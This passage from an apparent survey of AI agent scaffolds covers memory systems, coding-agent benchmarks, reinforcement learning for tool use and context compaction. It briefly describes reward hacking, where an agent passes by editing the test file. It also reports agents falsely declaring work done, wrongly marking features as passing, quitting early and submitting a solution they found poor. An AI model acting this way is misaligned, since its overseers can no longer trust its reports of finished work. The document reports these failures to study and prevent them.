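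When the context is about 70% full, the scaffold inserts a warning so the model can save what it needs. When the context is full, the scaffold removes enough messages to free about half of the window and writes a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. The removed messages stay in the database, but they return to the context only if the model searches for them. If the repository agent worked this way, it could copy the ban on editing the test file into the working context when the warning appeared. If it didn't, then once the message containing the ban was removed, the agent would have the rule only if the summary included it or a search retrieved it.

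After a function call, MemGPT's scaffold calls the model again immediately only if the model set a flag for this. Otherwise, the scaffold waits for an event, such as a user message, an alert that an upload has finished, or a timer. A timer can keep an agent active for weeks. The databases carry state over between calls but do not start them.

Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT with questions about details from earlier chats.

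| Model | Summary of earlier chats (%) | MemGPT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4 | 32.1 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3 | 93.4 |

The gain is large, but the comparison favours MemGPT because the models without it received only a summary of the earlier chats, which left out details, while MemGPT could search the full text. The history consisted of five sessions of about a dozen messages each, or about 3,000 tokens at the 50 tokens per message that Packer and colleagues assume elsewhere. It would have fitted in the context window of every model they tested. A comparison with the whole history in the prompt would have shown whether searching was better than reading everything.

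In another test, the model had to look up a code that led to a second code, and so on, for up to four additional lookups. GPT-4's accuracy fell to zero by the third additional lookup, even though the list of 140 pairs fit in its context. With MemGPT, GPT-4 searched repeatedly and kept succeeding. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo also did better with MemGPT than without it, but they began to fail at two additional lookups because they stopped searching too early. All three models had the same databases and functions, so the difference between them came from how they used these tools.

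### Diagrams of an agent's parts

By mid-2023, writers were describing agents as sets of connected parts. Weng (2023) called the language model the agent's "brain", with planning, memory and tool use as additional components. Planning includes breaking a task into subgoals and reflecting on past actions. Short-term memory is the model's use of what is in its context, and long-term memory is usually a database that the agent searches by similarity.

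In most of Weng's examples, the model itself does the planning in response to a prompt, although this diagram makes planning look separate from the model. One exception is LLM+P, in which a language model translates a problem into the planning language PDDL, a separate, conventional planning program solves it, and the model translates the solution back.

Sumers, Yao and two colleagues proposed a more detailed scheme, called CoALA, in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023). Two of the four had also worked on ReAct. The scheme draws on cognitive architectures, computer models of the mind that researchers had been building for decades, especially one called Soar. CoALA has four kinds of memory, shown here with examples from a coding agent.

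| Memory | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Information for the current decision, including active goals | The user's request and the latest error message |
| Episodic | Records of past experience | The log of last week's repair |
| Semantic | Knowledge about the world and the agent itself | parse_date is in dates.py |
| Procedural | The model's weights and the agent's code | A saved script that runs the tests |

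An agent's actions are either external, such as running a command, or internal. CoALA defines three internal actions. Retrieval copies information from long-term memory into working memory, reasoning adds new text to working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory. In each cycle, the agent proposes one or more actions, may evaluate them, selects one and carries it out.

The strongest argument for seeing an agent as a set of modules is that the same few terms describe very different systems. ReAct has reasoning and external actions but no writable long-term memory. Voyager adds procedural memory, and Generative Agents adds episodic and semantic memory.

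The scheme also helps designers decide what an agent may change. Sumers and colleagues describe a shopping assistant that may write to its record of each customer but can only read the list of products and its own code. They consider changes to an agent's own code much riskier than changes to its other memories, because they can introduce bugs or let the agent act against its designers' intentions. A programmer can enforce such permissions only if the stores are separate. Voyager's library provides some experimental support for separating them, since it worked in another agent.

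But a scheme can describe many agents without showing how much each module contributes. Almost every module in the diagram relies partly on the model. In Generative Agents, the model rates the importance of memories and writes the reflections, and in Voyager it writes the skills and checks them. CoALA also counts the model's weights as a kind of memory. Sumers and colleagues recognise that the boundaries are uncertain. Wikipedia could be part of an agent's knowledge or part of its environment, and they suggest deciding by how much control the agent has over it. They consider two prompts that depend closely on each other to be parts of one agent.

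Researchers still use the four categories. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) classifies its method as procedural memory and argues that this category has received the least explicit attention, because procedures are mostly hidden in the model's weights or scattered among prompts and scripts.

### Forms of storage and tests over several sessions

An agent can keep its notes in a plain text file, a table or a database that it searches by meaning. Du describes some of the trade-offs. Text placed in the context needs no extra software, but space is limited. A database of embeddings can hold millions of records and find those most similar to a query, but similarity does not show what caused what. A database with tables supports precise queries, such as finding which calls to a certain service failed in the last seven days, but someone has to design the tables beforehand.

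For the repository example, a text file would be enough because the agent has only a few notes and can read them all. A database becomes useful when reading every note would take too long or fill the context. A fair comparison of the two would store the same notes in both and use the same model to read them.

Tests of memory have also changed. Packer and colleagues tested recall by asking questions about old conversations, while newer benchmarks have the agent use what it learned in one session to act in a later one. On one of these, MemoryArena (2026), Du reports that task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when an agent with active memory was replaced by one with only a long context. This would be strong evidence that large context windows don't replace external memory. But the figure appears next to Du's incorrect accounts of Generative Agents and Voyager, so it needs to be checked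 against the original study.

The Voyager experiments do not support Du's conclusion from these three results that having memory often matters more than the choice of model. Voyager found 5.7 times as many different items when GPT-4 wrote its code as when GPT-3.5 did, while removing its library left performance on the early tools almost unchanged.

### Stale and badly chosen memories

A stored fact can become false. When the repository agent finds the bug, it might save the note "the leap-year condition in parse_date is reversed". The note is true until the agent corrects the condition. If the agent retrieves the note in a later session and doesn't check the code, it could reverse the condition again and bring the bug back.

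*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticises CoALA for having no separate rules for updating different kinds of memory. It argues that an agent should keep a factual claim until newer evidence replaces it, but let its memory of a passing experience fade unless the experience becomes part of a lasting pattern. The recency score in Generative Agents treats both the same way, so it lowers the rank of an old fact that is still true and keeps a false one ranked high if the agent retrieved it recently.

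Accurate memories can also hurt an agent's performance if they come from the wrong kind of task. In *Learning How to Remember*, Liang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents records of earlier attempts at similar tasks and tested the agents on ALFWorld, the household game, and ScienceWorld, a text game with elementary science experiments. The table gives the success rate on ALFWorld's familiar rooms and the average reward on ScienceWorld's test tasks.

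| Memory | ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | ScienceWorld, Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld, Qwen3-32B | ScienceWorld, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 19.2 | 62.9 | 43.7 |
| Complete records of earlier attempts | 67.1 | 17.6 | 74.3 | 41.7 |
| Notes from a trained memory model | 79.3 | 29.2 | 90.7 | 48.6 |

Complete records of past attempts helped both models on ALFWorld but slightly hurt both on ScienceWorld, where conditions vary more between tasks. The details of an old attempt can mislead an agent when a new task looks similar but isn't.

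Their solution was to train a small model, with 4 billion weights, to rewrite the records. For each past attempt it wrote several versions in different formats and at different levels of detail, and the agent tried new tasks with each. A version scored 0 if the agent failed. Otherwise its score was

s = 0.1 + 0.9 · (T_max − T) / (T_max − T_min)

where T is the number of steps the agent took. Training then made the small model more likely to write the versions with higher scores. The agent's own weights stayed the same throughout.

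The trained model also helped other agents. On ALFWorld, it raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 42.9% to 63.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 61.4% to 84.3%. On ScienceWorld, summaries of past successes often hurt performance, so Liang and colleagues used only lessons from failures.

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning*, also report large gains from stored experience. Their system retrieves similar past attempts and tips drawn from them, and it beat ReAct by 10 points on ALFWorld, 20 on WebShop and 31 on ScienceWorld. But it also reflects whenever something unexpected happens, so the comparison with ReAct doesn't measure the effect of stored experience alone.

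### Selective reminders

An agent can also ignore information that is already in its context. It may read a requirement early on and violate it later while fixing something else, or retry a command that has already failed. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) calls this behavioural state decay and tests whether well-timed reminders can prevent such mistakes.

Their system adds a second model, the memory agent, without changing the agent that does the task. At every step, the memory agent receives the task description, the last eight messages and a memory bank. The bank contains facts such as requirements and file locations, a record of what the task agent has tried, and progress notes that the task agent never receives. The memory agent first updates the bank by saving or deleting entries, then either writes a short reminder or does nothing. A reminder appears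 only in the task agent's next call.

Wu and colleagues used two benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks, and 85 of its 89 tasks gave valid results. τ²-Bench has 278 customer-service conversations in which the agent must follow a company's rules while talking to a simulated customer. Claude Opus 4.6 was the memory agent in all these runs.

| Task agent | Terminal-Bench, alone (%) | With memory agent (%) | τ²-Bench, alone (%) | With memory agent (%) |
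|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6 | 45.9 | 55.0 | 61.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5 | 45.9 | 66.2 | 68.7 |

In one conversation, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records showed an ordinary membership. Sonnet on its own gave compensation based on the customer's claim. With the memory agent, it received a reminder to rely on the verified record. In another case, Sonnet was about to change a ticket that the airline's rules did not allow it to change, and a reminder stopped it.

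Wu and colleagues ran Sonnet on τ²-Bench with several variants to find out which parts mattered. One showed it the entire bank at every step. Another made the memory agent write a reminder every time. A third removed the bank, so reminders could draw only on the task description and recent messages. They also tried Mem0, a general memory system that retrieves the ten stored items that best match a search by meaning and keywords.

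| Variant | Airline (%) | Retail (%) | Telecom (%) | All tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 alone | 68.0 | 49.1 | 55.3 | 55.0 |
| Selective reminders | 78.0 | 57.0 | 57.9 | 61.2 |
| Entire bank shown | 74.0 | 52.6 | 57.9 | 58.6 |
| Reminder at every step | 72.0 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 61.5 |
| Reminders without a bank | 62.0 | 54.4 | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| Mem0 | 68.0 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 60.8 |

Selective reminders beat showing the entire bank by 2.6 percentage points, even though the bank contained everything the reminders could draw on. This is at best suggestive evidence that an agent benefits from being shown only what is relevant at the moment, because the gap amounts to only seven of 278 tasks and each variant ran once. Wu and colleagues also report two different results for selective reminders on the retail tasks, 58.8% in the main comparison and 57.0% in this one.

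The case for staying silent is even weaker, because a reminder at every step did just as well overall. Wu and colleagues point out that selective reminders have the best average when the three areas are weighted equally (64.3% against 63.5%). That lead comes from the airline tasks, where the difference is three conversations out of 50.

A bigger problem is that the variant without a bank solved 169 tasks, compared with 170 for the full system and 153 for Sonnet alone. Most of the improvement may have come from a stronger model reading along and giving advice, and little from the stored notes. On the airline tasks, though, advice without a bank did worse than no advice. Opus alone also solved more of τ²-Bench (66.2%) than Sonnet with Opus as its memory agent, so a developer who can afford to call Opus at every step might do better to have Opus do the task itself.

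When Opus served as both task agent and memory agent, the reminders did not come from a stronger model. Scores still rose by about 2.5 points on each benchmark, but that is only two tasks on Terminal-Bench and seven on τ²-Bench.

### What a store leaves to the model

Du writes the relation between an agent and its memory as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

M is the store, x the current input and g the agent's active goals. R reads from the store, and the policy π chooses the action a. U then updates the store using the action, the feedback o and any reward r. The store only carries state from one call to the next, so other components must read it, act on its contents and decide what to write.

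Fixed rules, such as the scoring formula in Generative Agents, can do some of this. MemGPT uses a prompted model for most of it, and Liang and colleagues trained a model for it. The goal has its own place in Du's equation, which is sensible because an agent that has to search its memory for the goal may fail to find it or may not know to look.

Wu and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the model used as the memory agent. On a set of command-line tasks, they paired a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights, as the memory agent, with a larger Qwen model whose weights they kept fixed. Without a memory agent, the larger model earned an average reward of 0.709. Adding the untrained memory agent lowered this to 0.693. The reward rose to 0.720 after the memory agent was trained on examples from a stronger one, and to 0.734 after reinforcement learning. On Terminal-Bench, the trained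 memory agent raised the success rate from 37.6% to 41.1%, or three more tasks out of 85.

These gains are small, but they came from the memory agent getting better at choosing what to save and when to mention it, since the memory bank's design didn't change during training. Without that skill, adding a memory bank made the agent slightly worse.

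## Simpler scaffolds for models trained to act (from 2024)

By the end of 2023, designers had surrounded language models with task lists, critics and databases of notes. Agents that repair software then became simpler again, and their history is easy to follow because most of them were tested on the same benchmark, SWE-bench. It contains 2,294 real problem reports, known as issues, from 12 Python projects. The agent receives an issue and the project's code, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the agent has not seen. Two smaller sets cost less to run. Lite has 300 tasks, and Verified has 500 that human reviewers have checked.

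### Commands designed for a model

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo had trouble using a shell, the program in which people type commands to a computer. The shell had no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it gave no feedback when an edit was invalid. SWE-agent kept the ReAct loop but gave the model its own commands.

If a search with these commands finds more than 50 matches, the scaffold returns only a suggestion to search more narrowly. The file viewer displays 100 lines at a time. The edit command replaces a range of lines, and then a linter, a program that checks code without running it, looks for syntax errors. If it finds a serious one, the scaffold discards the edit and shows the model the error. Otherwise, the scaffold displays the result. The scaffold shortens all but the last five command results to one line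 each.

The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's results on SWE-bench Lite with one part of the design changed at a time.

| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0 |
| No linter | 15.0 |
| No edit command | 10.3 |
| No search commands | 15.7 |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0 |
| Viewer that shows the whole file | 12.7 |
| Old command results kept in full | 15.0 |
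| Ordinary shell only | 11.0 |

A difference of three percentage points is only nine tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The search command that showed one match at a time did worse than having no search command, because the model tended to step through every match and use up its budget.

The linter handled a small part of error correction. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that fell to 57.2% after a failed attempt, so catching errors early helped. Even with better commands, the agent had to find the correct fix itself. In just over half of the failures on Lite, its change did not fix the problem or fixed it too narrowly.

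### A fixed sequence of steps

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether software repair needed an agent. They argued that models misuse complicated tools and choose poorly when they have many possible actions. They also thought that models are bad at noticing a mistaken step, which then misleads all the later ones. In their system, the program determines the order of the steps and the model only completes each one.

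In the repository example, Agentless would show the model a list of files and have it pick the suspicious ones. It would then show the names of the functions in those files, and finally the code of parse_date, so that the model could pick the lines to change. The model would write 40 candidate repairs, called patches, and several tests meant to reproduce the fault. Agentless would keep the patches that broke the fewest existing tests, prefer those that passed a new test, and submit the most common one. If all 40 were wrong, the model could not look at another file.

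With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite, more than any open-source agent had solved before, at an average cost of $0.70 per issue. SWE-agent with the same model solved 18.3% at $2.53 per issue. Some commercial systems did better, and the best solved 43%.

Part of the lead over SWE-agent may come from choosing among 40 patches, much as simple retries beat Reflexion on HumanEval. The tests used to help choose were often poor. Of the 213 that reproduced a fault, only 94 showed it as fixed after the official repair was applied. Even so, in 2024 a fixed plan written by people could beat the plans GPT-4o made.

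### A hundred lines and a shell

In July 2025 the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, which has none of the special commands. Its only tool is the shell, which GPT-4 Turbo had trouble using. According to the news list on the SWE-bench site, it solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified with 100 lines of Python. The 100 lines cover only the agent itself, and Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the whole package at about 9,000 lines.

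Gulati, in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, reproduces the loop and the prompts of an early version. In outline, the loop is:

```
messages = [system prompt, task and instructions]
repeat:
    if the cost or step limit is reached:
        stop
    reply = model(messages)
    messages = messages + reply
    if reply does not contain exactly one command:
        messages = messages + error message
        continue
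    output = run(command) in a new shell
    if output begins with the completion phrase:
        stop and submit
    messages = messages + output      # or a notice that time ran out
```

Nothing is removed from the transcript, and the model receives all of it in every call. Each command runs in a new shell, so a change of folder lasts for only one command, but changes to files remain. The model ends the run by printing a fixed phrase.

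This scaffold has no separate planner, reflection step or memory store. The model can still write a plan in its reply, rerun a test to check its work or save notes to a file, all within the loop.

The prompt still gives some planning help by recommending a workflow: read the relevant files, write a script that reproduces the fault, edit the code, run the script again, test unusual cases and submit. The program doesn't enforce these steps. In Gulati's sample run, the model was asked to test a conjecture about sequences of whole numbers. It looked for existing code, wrote a script, ran it once and submitted without testing unusual cases.

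According to the project's README, *mini-swe-agent*, the team emphasised special tools and interfaces in 2024, but with more capable models "a lot of this is not needed at all". By May 2026, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* (Lieret and Jimenez, 2026) recommended the small agent over SWE-agent as the default choice.

The SWE-bench site also uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models. Its "bash only" results, named after a common shell, come from running every model with this agent so that differences in score reflect the models. In the official run of February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 with 75.8% each. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by the testing company Vals AI, has the newest results, which come from a separate set of runs. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0%, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro (96.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (96.2%). Vals AI has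 since stopped testing new models on this benchmark because the scores are so close to the maximum.

The model Command A has the lowest score on the same list, 7.8%, so this simple loop is of little use with a weak model. The rise to 97% doesn't measure planning alone, because the repairs are public and newer models may have seen them in training. Small differences in score also mean little, since GPT-5.2 scored 72.8% in the official run and 75.8% in Vals AI's.

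### How training teaches a model to act

With ReAct, PaLM needed solved examples in the prompt to produce thoughts and commands. The early mini-SWE-agent prompt contains only a sample reply that lists the files in a folder and an instruction to write a thought before each command. Newer models need so little guidance largely because developers train them by reinforcement learning on tasks that involve using tools.

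One widely used method is group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics and other developers have adapted for agents. For a coding task, the trainer has the model attempt the same repair several times from the same starting files, in a loop much like the one above. A program runs tests on each result and gives attempt i a reward rᵢ of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. The attempt's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

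Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training then changes the weights so that the model is more likely to produce the text it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely to produce the text it wrote in the others. The update leaves out the command results because the model did not write them.

Suppose two of eight attempts at the date repair succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If the successful attempts reran the test after editing and the others did not, training makes rerunning the test more likely, without anyone having to write an example of it. In the same way, training can favour reading an error message before editing, or dropping a plan after a command fails.

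If all eight attempts at a task fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them, so it has to succeed occasionally before this training can help. Developers therefore often fine-tune a model on recorded runs first, as Yao and colleagues did with the smaller PaLM models. Because the reward applies to the whole attempt, training makes the useless steps in a successful run more probable along with the useful ones.

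The model learns only what the reward measures. If an attempt passes because the model edited the test file, this training encourages it to do the same again. The remedy is to grade with a clean copy of the tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) restores the test files before grading, whereas the benchmark previously relied on an instruction not to edit them.

Reasoning models also learn to reason between tool calls, which developers call interleaved thinking. This is the ReAct pattern without the examples, and it lets the model change its plan for the date repair when the error message arrives.

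Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the improvement since 2024 comes from this training. The new models also differ from earlier ones in size and training text, and the leading companies publish few experiments that separate these causes.

### Comparisons with the model held fixed

If models now learn planning and error correction in training, an elaborate scaffold should help new models less than it helped old ones. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* collects results for the same model in different scaffolds, and Vals AI tested two models both in mini-SWE-agent and in their developers' own coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

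Williams, Farris and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Serve*, made the same comparison on 53 harder tasks, which involve adding features to SGLang, a program that runs language models for many users at once. The median reference solution changes 553 lines in seven files. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

| Model | Test | Shell-only scaffold (%) | Richer scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
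| GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-bench Lite | 11.0 | 18.0 (SWE-agent) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 52.8 | 63.2 (SWE-agent) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 74.2 | 76.2 (developer's own) |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 82.6 | 76.4 (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Verified | 88.6 | 85.8 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-Serve | 75.5 | 73.6 (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 5 | SWE-Serve | 75.5 | 69.8 (Claude Code) |

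The richer scaffold was well ahead with the two oldest models and behind with the four newest. This is consistent with the extra parts mostly making up for weak models. However, the rows come from different teams, and according to the survey, settings such as reasoning and the number of retries do not always match.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 may have done better in mini-SWE-agent than in their developers' products simply because they did more work there. Both spent about four times as long on each task, at two to three times the cost. Williams and colleagues set both models they tested to maximum reasoning effort in every scaffold and ran each combination three times. The gap they found was nine attempts out of 159 for Claude Opus 5 and three for GPT-5.6 Sol.

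METR, formerly ARC Evals, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It needs to know whether a plain scaffold makes models look less capable than they are. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Code and Codex with two METR scaffolds. One is a simple ReAct loop. In the other, Triframe, one model call gives advice before every action, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

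METR repeated the comparison on many random resamples of its results. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, though the second favors Triframe. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

The transcripts suggest why a richer scaffold might not help. Both products' prompts encourage to-do lists, and in one run Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway instead of starting again. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although no user was present. Both products are designed mainly for people who check in on the work, so a test without people may understate their value.

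### Evidence that scaffolds still matter

Other researchers think the choice of scaffold still changes results too much to ignore. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a 9.5-point gap between two scaffolds running Claude Opus 4.5, and a gain of 14 to 16 points for Grok 4 when its developer's own scaffold replaced SWE-agent. In another of its examples, simplifying the scaffold helped, as cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. The scaffolds being compared usually differ in many ways at once, so the overall scores don't show which part caused the difference.

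Starace (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, using a set of general tasks that require browsing the web and reading files. Starace tested five models in each of three scaffolds. One was ReAct, another wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the third made separate calls for planning, acting and rating progress. On the harder tasks, a model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds differed by 6 to 20 points. The difference for Claude Opus 4.7 was 14 points, or 28 after Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this.

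This is the best evidence against the idea that scaffolds only help weak models, but it has two weaknesses. The ReAct agent had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so some of the gap may come from the tools. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. The separate planning call may have done planning that a model would do itself with reasoning on, and the experiment doesn't show whether the planner would still help in that case.

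*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also reports large effects, this time on customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ReAct was the worst of four scaffolds for all three models. But with only 15 tasks for each combination of model and scaffold, a difference of 0.267 is four tasks, and chance alone could account for a difference of about two.

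Dan and colleagues found smaller effects in a much larger comparison. They ran three open models on 642 coding tasks in mini-SWE-agent and in Pi and OpenCode, two scaffolds that add special tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent (%) | Pi (%) | OpenCode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

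The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in which runs succeeded. This may understate how much scaffolds matter, because the choice of model explained only 2.7%, and two of the models had almost no room to improve. All three scaffolds are also simple loops, so the experiment compares sets of tools and does not test planners or memory. Inkling, the weakest model, was the most sensitive to the scaffold, but extra tools did not reliably help it, and it did worse in Pi than with the shell alone.

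The choice of scaffold had a clearer effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, with nearly the same success rate. For an agent that runs all day, halving token use could matter more than a one-point gain in accuracy.

Dan and colleagues also found that testing the code after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of success for all three models, whatever the scaffold. The typical failed run contained 1.6 to 2.0 times as much model output as the typical successful one. SWE-agent's failures in 2024 were also longer, averaging 21 steps, while its successes took a median of 12. In both years, failing agents kept working without a correct repair or a way to recognise that they lacked one.

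There is little sign that a separate planner or critic improves on a plain loop for coding models that reason between tool calls. These results do not show that a model needs no tools, because the shell is itself a powerful interface to decades of programs for searching, editing and testing. They also provide little evidence about work that lasts for days.

Very long runs expose the weakness of a transcript that only grows. If the first prompt has b tokens and each step adds s more, the input over N calls comes to

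N·b + s·N(N − 1)/2

With b = 2,000 and s = 1,000, a 50-step run sends the model about 1.3 million tokens in total, with 51,000 in the last call. Doubling the run to 100 steps almost quadruples the total. The mini-SWE-agent loop never shortens the transcript, which would fill a one-million-token context window after about a thousand steps.

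## Runs longer than one context window (from 2025)

Once the transcript fills the context window, the scaffold can't call the model again without removing something. The model's performance usually suffers before that, because of context rot. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's effective context window as the longest context over which it still reasons well enough. This is often much shorter than the official limit.

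Part of the problem is that mistaken assumptions, outdated search results and abandoned programs stay in the context and influence everything written after them, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*. A model that can solve a problem from a clean start often fails when its context includes its own flawed attempt. Some models also change their behaviour near the limit. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work too early when, by its own estimate, it was nearing the end of its context window, a behaviour the company calls "context anxiety".

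### Clearing, compaction and context resets

The simplest remedy is to delete old tool results, as SWE-agent did in 2024 by shortening all but the last five. The model's own messages and commands stay, so the agent still has its plan, and it can reread a file if it needs to. It can't recover every result this way, though. Once the agent in the repository example has edited parse_date, running the test no longer produces the original error message. Even so, *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lindenbauer and colleagues in which hiding old tool results matched model-written summaries on SWE-bench Verified in both cost and success rate.

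Clearing results only delays the problem, because messages and commands also accumulate. Compaction goes further and replaces most of the transcript with a shorter version, usually a summary by the same model. A typical scaffold adds a step like this before each call:

```
if length(context) > threshold:
    summary = model(context + "Summarise the work so that it can continue.")
    context = system prompt + task + summary + latest steps
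```

The threshold must be below the window's limit so that the request for a summary still fits. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, Codex works roughly this way, while Claude Code first tries measures that take less compute, such as compressing large tool results.

A scaffold could keep the full history and write a fresh summary from it before every call, but this would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, with Claude Fable 5, reading a history of 800,000 tokens would cost $8, and writing a summary of 100,000 tokens would cost $5 and take about 26 minutes. Agents therefore continue from the compacted version, and the next compaction summarises the previous summary along with the newer work. The agent cannot recover a lost detail unless it can search the stored history. Codex warns users that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate. A summary can also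 leave out rules that the user set.

In a context reset, the scaffold discards the whole context and starts a new one with a written handover note. Anthropic used resets with Sonnet 4.5 because its context anxiety could persist after compaction. A reset gives the model a clean start, but the note has to contain everything the next session needs, and each handover takes extra time and tokens. (Anthropic dropped the resets for later models.)

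Suppose the repository agent has corrected the leap-year condition but not yet rerun the test. The three remedies would leave it with different contexts:

| Remedy | What the next call contains |
|---|---|
| Clearing old results | The request, all earlier thoughts and commands, and a short notice where the code of dates.py used to be |
| Compaction | The request, a summary of the repair so far, and the latest command with its result |
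| Context reset | The scaffold's standard opening prompt and a handover note stating that the test still has to be rerun |

### Progress files and feature lists

The handover can also consist of files that the agent updates as it works. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long run to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each starting with no memory of the last. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop with compaction and gave it only a short request, such as "build a clone of the claude.ai website". The agent fell short in two ways. Early on, it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half finished and undocumented, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, the agent would start a new session, see that much of the work existed, and declare the job done.

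To solve this, Anthropic gave the first session a different prompt from all the others. This session, the initialising agent, writes a list of features, a progress file called claude-progress.txt, and a script that starts the application. It also makes the first commit in git, which stores successive versions of a project's files, but it does not build the product.

For the claude.ai clone, the list had more than 200 features, all marked as failing at the start. One entry is for the "New Chat" button, which should create a new conversation. The entry has five steps for checking this, from opening the main page to looking for the conversation in the sidebar, and ends with the field "passes": false.

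In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) of Anthropic describe what each later session does.

1. It finds the project folder and reads the progress file.
2. It runs the start-up script and checks that the application works.
3. It chooses one feature that does not yet pass.
4. It builds the feature and tries it out in a browser.
5. If the feature works, it commits the code and marks the feature as passing.
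6. If any features are left, the scaffold starts another session with an empty context.

Like BabyAGI, this system keeps a task list outside the context, but its list has a fixed length and a way to check each item, so the run has a definite end. When the work may look finished at the start of a new session, the list also provides evidence that it is not.

Later sessions rely on what the model has written in the files, so if one session wrongly marks a feature as passing, later ones will probably skip it. The team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text, but the format doesn't prevent this. Wilson also mentions that a list of hundreds of features, written before any code, could force later sessions to follow mistaken design decisions. In the repository example, the ban on editing the test file would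 also have to be in one of these files or in the standard prompt.

### The session log

A log can contain everything that happens in a run, not just what the model selects for its progress files. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service from 2026 that runs agents on the company's servers. In the first version, the session record, the scaffold and the agent's working files were all in one container, an isolated environment on a server, so the session was lost if the container failed.

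The later version separates the three. The session is an append-only log, which means that the scaffold can add events to it but never change earlier ones. The scaffold runs elsewhere and keeps nothing that has to survive a crash. The agent's code runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that the scaffold uses like any other tool. Recovery from a crash works roughly as follows:

```
wake(sessionId):                          # start a new copy of the scaffold
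    events = getSession(sessionId)        # fetch the log
    repeat from the last event:
        context = choose and arrange(events)
        output = model(context)
        emitEvent(sessionId, output)      # record it before going on
        run any tool call and record the result
```

If the sandbox fails instead, the scaffold reports this to the model as a failed tool call, and the model can retry in a new sandbox.

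The log keeps the original events, though the scaffold may summarise or drop some of them when it builds the next context. A function called getEvents can retrieve any stretch of the log. Anthropic chose this design because nobody can reliably predict which tokens later steps will need. Compaction can therefore be reversed, but the agent has to notice that something is missing before it can look for it.

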